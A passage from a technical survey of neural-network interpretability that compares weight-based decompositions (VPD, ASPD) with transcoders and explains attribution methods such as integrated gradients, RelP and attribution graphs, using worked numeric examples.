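Keeping only the model's important subcomponents raises the loss by just 0.23, but this undoes the improvement from the last 88% of the training compute. The decomposition therefore captures the model's basic abilities better than its finer ones. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that placing a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features in a single layer of GPT-4 preserved performance equivalent to only about 10% of its training compute, but they caution that the two models may not be comparable.

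The adversarial results are less encouraging. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. A model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents makes the predictions worse than uniform guessing. Random combinations give a divergence of only about 0.24, which suggests that the harmful ones are rare. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because of the noise problem, but they expect that much more is achievable. They also say it is unclear how much robustness is needed before explanations of single inputs can safely be combined.

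### VPD against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP layers of the same model with transcoders, either ordinary or cross-layer, and compared the rise in loss with VPD's. VPD's was smaller at every level of sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per MLP layer or active parameters. But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally train to match each layer's output, so the comparison gave VPD an advantage.

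They therefore trained new transcoders on the final predictions as well, and VPD's lead disappeared. The results also depended on whether each transcoder received the residual stream from the original model or one that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the rise in loss for ordinary transcoders, which was smallest when they were trained and tested on the same type of input.

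| | Tested on original streams | Tested on streams with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original streams | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on streams with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders could match or beat VPD in the setup they were trained for, but failed badly in the other setup. They had apparently learned to correct for one another's errors, which the original layers don't do. VPD's result barely changed between setups, as expected of a replacement built from the layer's own weights. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust, raising the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced a single layer and by 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four.

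The interpretability comparison tested whether a language model could pick out the one text on which a unit wasn't active from several on which it was. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, provided that tokens with an importance below 0.1 didn't count. They scored better than the transcoders trained on final predictions.

### Does VPD find the model's own pieces?

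If a model has a fixed set of mechanisms, VPD shouldn't find more of them when it is given more subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count uses a stricter cut-off than the figure of about 10,000.) Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their available features.

Different runs of VPD don't find the same subcomponents. For each subcomponent in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar one in another run that differed only in its random seed. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, but only 0.28 for the two together. The write directions of transcoders reached 0.81 when the transcoders were trained on layer outputs, but 0.44 when they were trained on final predictions. The training objective may therefore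 explain much of the gap, since a model's predictions constrain the inside of a layer less tightly than the layer's own output.

This low agreement also weakens the paper's evidence that VPD rarely splits its subcomponents. Between a small and a large transcoder, 57% of the small one's features matched more than one feature in the large one, which suggests that the large one had split them. For VPD the figure was 2.7%. But a match required a cosine above 0.5, and many VPD subcomponents have no match that close even in another run of the same size, so double matches would be rare whether or not VPD splits its subcomponents. The steady number of subcomponents in use is better evidence, though it shows only that VPD settles on a certain number of them. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one.

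### Editing one subcomponent by hand

A subcomponent is part of a weight matrix, so researchers can edit it directly. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for subcomponents that matter on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They found several in the W_out matrix of one MLP layer and chose one to edit. They kept its read direction v and replaced its write direction u with a multiple of the vocabulary vector for "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o".

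Like ROME, this edit is a rank-one change to W_out, but the decomposition had already supplied the read direction, so the researchers only had to choose the write direction.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank change to the same matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both. The edit shows that the read direction picks out the right contexts. But they say they picked this task because the model had subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so the edit doesn't show that most behaviours have dedicated subcomponents. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon case study, fine-tuned the same model through its subcomponents. Performance improved when its author restricted training to the one subcomponent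 whose description mentioned only German.

### Tying subcomponents to activation features

VPD learns mainly from the final predictions, which may be a weak signal for a matrix deep inside a large model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, propose a method called ASPD that trains on the output of the matrix itself. It also decides which subcomponents are active by using a sparse code for the residual stream, similar to a sparse autoencoder's. If r is the residual stream just before or just after the matrix, ASPD approximates the output y = W x as

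ŷ = Σ_c s_c(r) (v_c · x) u_c

Here s_c(r) is 1 if feature c of the code is active and 0 otherwise. Training minimises both the error in ŷ and the error in a decoder's reconstruction of r from the same code. Each feature therefore describes part of the residual stream and switches one subcomponent on or off. Each term is close to a rank-one version, with an on-off gate, of the transforms in the sparse mixtures that Lindsey and colleagues studied.

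To test the method, Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models, with about 32 subcomponents active per token. They compared ASPD with VPD and with a transcoder trained to imitate the single matrix. The table gives the intruder scores. Guessing would score 0.2.

| | GPT-2 Small, W_in | Gemma 2 2B, W_out | Qwen3 8B, attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
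| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 only | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

VPD was close to chance on the two larger models. Its subcomponents in Gemma were also highly redundant. The sets of tokens that activated two subcomponents had an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. But Cao and colleagues used the same VPD loss weights for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues report that the importance loss weight usually needs tuning for each new model. The results show that VPD doesn't transfer easily to larger models, but better settings might help.

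The intruder test measures when a subcomponent is active. In ASPD, a residual stream feature determines this, and such features are often easy to interpret regardless of what the subcomponent does. Cao and colleagues therefore also tested what subcomponents write. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and found the feature that each subcomponent affected most. A language model then rated how similar each subcomponent and its feature were in meaning, from 1 to 3. ASPD's pairs scored 0.30 to 1.02 points higher than random pairs, depending on the model. VPD's pairs ranged from 0.02 points lower than random pairs to 0.31 points higher. What an ASPD subcomponent writes therefore tends to fit the context in which it is active, though not closely in every model.

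In an editing test on Qwen3 8B, deleting the ASPD subcomponents with the largest estimated effect on a chosen output feature was 6.7 times as well targeted as deleting random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. But only 5.3% of the total change was in the chosen feature. The transcoder reached almost the same share, 5.0%, even though its ratio to random deletion was only 2.5. ASPD's larger ratio therefore mostly reflects how poorly targeted its random deletions were.

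### Is a transcoder a parameter decomposition?

Cao and colleagues argue that a transcoder is a special case of their method. Drop the requirement to rebuild r, let the gate read the matrix's own input x, and switch subcomponent c on when v_c · x is positive. Its contribution is then

ReLU(v_c · x) u_c

which is a transcoder feature without biases. The detector now both decides whether the subcomponent is active and sets its strength. ASPD separates these roles, so the pattern that switches a subcomponent on can differ from the direction it reads.

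The algebra is right, but it works only because ASPD doesn't require the subcomponents to add up to W. The lookup table from the copying example would satisfy ASPD's training objective, which depends only on the subcomponents that are switched on. The editing test subtracts u_c v_cᵀ from W, but training doesn't guarantee that W contains that piece. In this respect, ASPD is more like a sparse replacement than like VPD.

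Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's requirements to the transcoder. Training the pieces to add up to W lowered its intruder score from 0.60 to 0.36 on Qwen3 8B, and training it to withstand random removals lowered it to 0.22. Removing the second requirement from a version of VPD with ASPD's local training signal slightly raised the scores on the two larger models but made edits less well targeted. They left both requirements out of ASPD, though they accept that training with random removals encourages pieces that can be edited in any combination and discourages feature splitting. ASPD thus gains interpretability on larger models by giving up the property considered essential for faithfulness in the VPD paper, and nobody has yet shown both on a model of that size.

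### Joining the two halves of an MLP layer

A subcomponent of W_in or W_out, like a singular vector of W_in, covers only half of an MLP layer, so getting a complete unit requires finding which subcomponents of the two matrices act together. Cao and colleagues rank pairs by how well the W_in subcomponent's write direction aligns with the W_out subcomponent's read direction and how often both are active on the same tokens. In one layer of GPT-2 Small, a W_in subcomponent active on names such as NBC and Fox paired most strongly with a W_out subcomponent active in news contexts generally. But this score treats the connection between subcomponents as linear. Bushnaq and colleagues have preliminary evidence that VPD's subcomponents interact through the neurons more simply than they might have, and leave a full account to future work.

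### Attention as pair detection

In an attention layer, the same split gives detectors for pairs of positions. At position s, a head scores an earlier position t by the dot product of the query W_Q x_s and the key W_K x_t. If the query matrix is Σ_c a_c p_cᵀ and the key matrix is Σ_d b_d q_dᵀ, the score is

Σ_c Σ_d (p_c · x_s)(a_c · b_d)(q_d · x_t)

apart from a constant scale. Each term reads one pattern at s and another at t, and a_c · b_d says how strongly the combination raises or lowers the score. If the two readings are 2 and 3 and a_c · b_d is 0.5, the pair adds 3. If either pattern is absent, it adds nothing. The model studied by Bushnaq and colleagues also rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so a_c · b_d depends on the distance between s and t as well.

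The query and key matrices determine only where information comes from. The value matrix W_V reads from the stream at t, and the output matrix W_O writes the result to the stream at s. If A_st is the weight that softmax gives to position t, the head adds

Σ_t A_st W_O W_V x_t

to position s. The read directions of W_V therefore determine what the head picks up, and the write directions of W_O determine what it adds. Since the weights A_st sum to 1, a pair of patterns matters only if it raises one position's score relative to the others.

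One query subcomponent in the four-layer model responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually causally important only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "it is". Two key subcomponents respond to those words, and without a match to one of them, the query subcomponent has little effect on where the head attends. The detector is crude because a verb can also match an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

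A subcomponent of W_Q or W_K can span all the heads in a layer, whereas most earlier work analysed attention one head at a time. Each subcomponent has one read direction, and its write vector has a separate section for each head. Bushnaq and colleagues used this to study attention to the previous token. In the second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on that token, and several others also attend strongly to recent tokens. One pair of subcomponents, one from W_Q and one from W_K, raised the scores of recent positions in most of the layer's six heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. Both members of the pair are important on more than 96% of tokens, so they respond to distance and hardly to content. The heads seem to read largely different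 parts of the residual stream, which may let the layer pass on more information about recent tokens than one head could.

ASPD can also find such pairs. In one of GPT-2 Small's induction heads, Cao and colleagues found a query subcomponent that is active on names and a key subcomponent that is active on tokens that follow names. Deleting the pair from the weights suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. But at a second "John", the head has to attend to the token that followed the first "John", not one that followed "Mary", and this pair doesn't distinguish between names.

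## Assigning credit through detectors and output vectors

A decomposition lists a layer's units, and the list is the same for every text the model reads. Explaining a particular answer also requires knowing how much each unit, or each part of the input, contributed to it. Researchers call these contributions attributions. Calculating them is a separate problem from finding the units, because a good list of units doesn't come with a rule for assigning credit, and an exact rule can assign credit to units that nobody can interpret.

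### Two ways to divide one number

Attribution starts from a single number to divide up. For an MLP layer with output y, one can choose a direction r and explain the reading y · r. The direction could be a token's unembedding vector or the detector of a later unit. Replacing y with the sum over units gives

y · r = Σ_i a_i (v_i · r) + c · r

where a_i is the activation of unit i and c is the layer's output bias. Unit i therefore contributes a_i (v_i · r).

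In the earlier example with three ReLU neurons, the input (2, 1) gave activations of 2, 3 and 0 and an output of (3, 3). If r = (0, 1), the reading is the output's second coordinate, 3. The output vectors (0, 3), (1, −1) and (5, 5) have dot products of 3, −1 and 5 with r. Multiplying these by the activations gives the neurons' contributions, which are 6, −3 and 0.

The simplest way to divide the same reading among the input's coordinates is gradient times input, which multiplies each coordinate by the derivative of the reading with respect to it. Here the derivatives are the second row of the Jacobian, (2, −1), so the coordinates get 2 × 2 = 4 and −1 × 1 = −1. These also add up to 3, because the two divisions are the row totals and column totals of one table:

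| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Unit 2 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | −1 | 3 |

Completeness is the requirement that the shares add up to the total. Unit contributions always satisfy it once the bias term is included. Gradient times input satisfies it here but not in general, as shown earlier.

### Integrated gradients

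The gradient can be zero for an input that affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit for that rise.

Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image or a zero vector. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies the average by the change in each coordinate:

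IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so x gets 2 × ½ = 1. The shares always add up to F(x) − F(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 gradient computations approximates the integral.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method that meets a few reasonable requirements. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave sets of requirements that only integrated gradients meets. Accepting those requirements is still a choice. For example, a function might return the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the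 credit to the first number, while the Shapley method, which averages over the orders in which the numbers could change, gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer somewhat subjective.

### The silent unit

Unit 3 in the worked example contributes nothing and has a gradient of zero, yet it affects what happens when the first coordinate is set to zero. The reading rises from 3 to 4, although the first coordinate's credit of 4 suggests it would fall to −1. The first coordinate was keeping unit 3 off, so with the input (0, 1), unit 3 switches on and adds 5.

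Integrated gradients doesn't necessarily fix this. From a baseline of (0, 0), unit 3 stays off along the whole line to (2, 1), so the credits are again 4 and −1. From a baseline of (0, 1), the slope is −3 while unit 3 is on and 2 after it switches off halfway along. The average is −½, so the first coordinate gets −1, which is the change in the reading from 4 to 3. Both 4 and −1 are correct credits for the first coordinate, but 4 is its share of the reading given which units are on, while −1 is the difference between the readings at two inputs.

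Credit for units also depends on how the network implements its function, which credit for inputs can ignore. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) lists "implementation invariance" among the standard requirements, meaning that two networks that compute the same function should give identical attributions. Unit contributions can't satisfy this. Splitting unit 1 into two identical neurons, each with the output vector (0, 1.5), leaves the function and the input credits unchanged but replaces one contribution of 6 with two of 3. This dependence on implementation is appropriate if the aim is to describe how this particular network computes its answer.

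### From one unit to a later one

If r is the detector k′ of a unit in a later layer, the same formula gives the connection between the two units. With the normalisation divisor held fixed and folded into k′, the earlier unit adds

a_i (v_i · k′)

to the later unit's input. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that this separates into two factors. The activation a_i changes with the text, while v_i · k′ depends only on the weights. In the example, unit 3 has the strongest fixed connection to r, 5, but contributes nothing on this input.

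Connections can also pass through attention. If a head at the later position attends to the earlier position with weight A, the earlier unit contributes A a_i (k′ · W_O W_V v_i), where W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. Both A and a_i change with the text.

This separation is the main reason for using transcoders to trace computations through MLP layers. The connection between sparse autoencoder features on either side of an MLP layer runs through the layer's neurons, and its strength changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine finding that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one text. That wouldn't show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. With a transcoder, one can look at the weights instead. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 Small, the token embeddings with the largest dot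 products with the detector included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects Polish and similar surnames. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses the same property to trace features through an image generator. Its transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs about as well as autoencoders or slightly better.

### Attribution graphs

Repeating this step backwards from an answer produces an attribution graph. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, each graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active transcoder features at each position, the most likely next tokens, and error terms. Each edge is one node's contribution to another.

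The contributions add up exactly because the method freezes whatever would make them nonlinear. It holds the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values on the prompt, and replaces the MLP neurons with the transcoder. It then adds an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's. The resulting model has the same logits as the original, and each feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges plus any bias. A transcoder with random weights would also match the original logits, with nearly everything in the error terms, so the match is no evidence that the transcoder is good. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there.

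The 18-layer research model, for example, completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote its word's first letter, and the paths meet in features that promote "DAG".

Computing a graph is fast once the transcoders exist. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a few seconds for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion, tracing back from at most 7,500 features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma 3 4B with images as well as text.

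### Pruning, and units that act through others

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers keep only the nodes that matter most. Counting only direct edges to the answer would miss nodes that act through other nodes. Suppose 80% of the input to an answer comes from feature P and 20% from feature Q, but P gets 75% of its own input from Q. Q's direct share is 0.2, but its total influence is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8.

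Ameisen and colleagues calculate this for the whole graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the answer, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

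To test whether influence is the right measure, they removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and recorded how much the original model's predictions changed. Total influence predicted the change best, followed by the direct edge to the answer and then the feature's activation.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, and researchers usually group similar features by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to automate this grouping, but its method ignores each feature's layer and position, as well as the connections between features.

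### Testing a graph by intervention

A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers need to test whether it also holds for the original. They change a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Ameisen and colleagues did this for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature.

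Some of this agreement is almost guaranteed. With attention frozen, a direct edge is an activation times fixed weights, so changing the first feature must change the second. Only the effects further along the path really test the graph, and the replacement predicts those less well, as described earlier. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to push features to large negative values to change the answer, and they usually reported the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. Their experiments support the broad outline of a graph better than its individual edges.

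### What the graph leaves out

Freezing attention hides why the model attends to particular tokens. Given a text about "Aunt Sally" that later repeats "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to option B, but not how it identified B as correct.

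Inactive features cause the problem that unit 3 illustrates. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar names in Haiku switch off "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph contains only active features. One remedy is to compare the prompt with a similar one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and include the features active on either prompt. The researcher must then guess in advance which comparison matters.

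Error terms can also dominate a graph. In the graph for a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so it was impossible to trace why the model refused.

### Credit rules for gated neurons

A graph made of the model's own neurons needs no transcoder and has no reconstruction errors, but the rule for assigning credit must account for the neurons' nonlinearity. Activation patching, the standard way to measure a unit's effect, copies the unit's activation from a second prompt into the first and records how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every unit. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient, but the estimates can be poor in deep networks.

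*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output's score back through the network one layer at a time. In a transformer, this mostly means computing a gradient while treating certain quantities as constants.

| Operation | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | The divisor is constant |
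| Attention | The attention weights are constant |
| Swish(g) = g · σ(g) | The factor σ(g) is constant |
| Product of two readings | Each reading gets half the usual gradient |

Here σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)). Holding σ(g) constant avoids misleading slopes. For example, Swish reaches its minimum value of −0.28 at g = −1.28, where its slope is zero, so ordinary gradient times input would give g no credit. With σ(g) fixed at 0.22, g gets the whole −0.28.

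The last row is the half rule, which corrects the doubling in gated neurons described earlier. If g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is 5.7. Gradient times input with σ(g) held constant gives 5.7 to each reading, or 11.4 in total, whereas the half rule gives 2.9 to each. Arora and colleagues point out that without this correction, credit would double at every gated layer, so a path through ten of them would have its credit multiplied by 1,024. Integrated gradients also splits credit evenly for a plain product g · u with a baseline of zero.

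Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. RelP also did better in the other seven models. But its advantage seems to depend on the task and the size of the units. When Arora and colleagues used it to select connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1, its average error was 0.08, the same as for a method using ordinary gradients.

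### How few neurons a behaviour needs

In their main experiment, Arora and colleagues tested verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has", and after "The secretary near the cars" it should prefer "has". They ranked units by their credit for this preference on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the top units on 40 other pairs. Replacing all the other units' activations with their averages should preserve the preference, and replacing only the top units' activations should destroy it.

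With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons were a hundred times smaller than those made of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than those made of sparse autoencoder features. RelP eliminated this remaining difference in size, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. It also needed only one backward pass through the model, while integrated gradients needed ten. The pattern was the same when the method used only the original sentences, without their counterparts.

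The circuits are small partly because credit is more concentrated in a few neurons than in a few output coordinates. But verb agreement is a simple behaviour, and the learned features in this comparison came from autoencoders, not transcoders. The result shows that circuits built from neurons can be small, but it doesn't settle whether circuits built from transcoder features would be smaller.

Arora and colleagues found that about 100,000 connections between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons preserved over 80% of the behaviour. Measuring only the direct effect of each connection worked better than also including effects through intermediate neurons, probably because those neurons have connections of their own, so including the indirect effects would count the same paths more than once.

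### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They kept neurons whose credit was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens, and manually excluded 12 that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions. From the remaining 257, they selected 23 neurons, which formed six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", saying a capital, and saying "Austin". Earlier researchers had found the same categories in another model with cross-layer transcoders.

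To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the top answer in ways that fit the group's label. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. They also tried 50 such questions while varying a single neuron from the group for saying a capital. On most of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

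These experiments are good evidence that the model first works out the state and then its capital. They are weaker evidence about the circuit as a whole, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and picked a multiplier for each group. The roles of the other 234 neurons remain unexplained.

### Contributions that cancel

The number of units behind an answer also depends on how one counts. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) writes a token's logit as a sum of activations times the dot products of output vectors with the token's direction, as in the formula above, and includes attention as well as MLP neurons. In 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution. It took between 3,000 and 200,000 components to account for most of the sum of the contributions' absolute values, but only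 dozens to account for most of the net. In a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, 53 components reached 90% of the net.

In the three-neuron example, the contributions of 6 and −3 have an absolute total of 9, so reaching 90% of it requires both active units. The net total is 3, which unit 1 exceeds on its own. But unit 1 alone would give a reading of 6, twice the actual value, so a count based on the net total can leave out units that lower the reading.

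Oskin therefore also tested components by removing them. Eight components at the position of the prediction were enough to produce the same token when all the others at that position were set to zero. Eight random components never produced it in 115 predictions. This is a lenient test, since it requires only the same top token and leaves the earlier positions intact. The six weight subcomponents that were enough to predict "her" in the previous section also passed a test of this kind, but failed once other combinations of subcomponents were switched back on. The small sets also cover only the last step of a prediction, which typically draws on 1% to 3% of the model's components when traced all the way back.

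### Finding units from their contributions

The methods described so far define the units first and then assign credit to them. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) reverses this order with a method called CODEC. It calculates each neuron's contribution to an output on many inputs, then trains a sparse autoencoder on these contributions instead of the activations. The autoencoder finds "modes", which are groups of neurons that tend to drive outputs together.

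A unit's activation can be quite different from its contribution. In the worked example, unit 2 is the most active, but its contribution to the output is negative. The modes in the paper cover only positive contributions, so they would include unit 1 and leave out unit 2.

Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50,000 images and integrated gradients for the logit of the predicted class. They treated each channel, a set of neurons that apply the same detector at different places in the image, as one unit. At every layer, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were. The modes also matched image classes better than modes trained on activations did, especially in the middle layers. This is partly because the contributions are calculated from the predicted class's logit and so contain information about that class.

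The interventions are stronger evidence. Removing 2% of a layer's channels, chosen from the two modes most correlated with the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, choosing channels this way worked better than choosing them from activation modes. The same was true in a vision transformer, though removing channels was less effective there. In models of the retina, CODEC showed how the pattern a cell responds to changes with the combination of active modes.

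A mode is a group of existing neurons, not a single detector with one output vector, and the groups depend on the output chosen for the attribution. For language models, Melander and colleagues have so far studied only how the method scales, so it is unknown whether the modes would be useful there.

### From one prompt to a general mechanism

Credit assigned on one prompt doesn't describe a general mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues, who build attribution graphs from weight subcomponents, argue that explaining such a graph is not the same as explaining the network's computation. A contribution of 6 from one unit to another could be an activation of 2 times a connection of 3, or an activation of 6 times a connection of 1. In either case, the contribution doesn't show when the first unit would be active on other text.

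The fixed connections v_i · k′ hold for every input, but with millions of features sharing one residual stream, nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that even among the strongest one-millionth of connections in their 18-layer model, many linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Many of the strongest connections to a feature that promotes the names of games came from features with no clear relation to games.

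Multiplying each connection by the earlier feature's average activation, weighted by how active the later feature is, gave more sensible lists. Studying a narrow task also worked. Among features active on two-digit addition problems, most of the fixed connections made sense. For instance, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into features for sums ending in 5. This mechanism applies to many problems, whereas the graph for 36 + 59 covers only one.

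However, if one feature reliably switches another off, weighting by joint activity removes even a strong connection between them, because the two are rarely active together.
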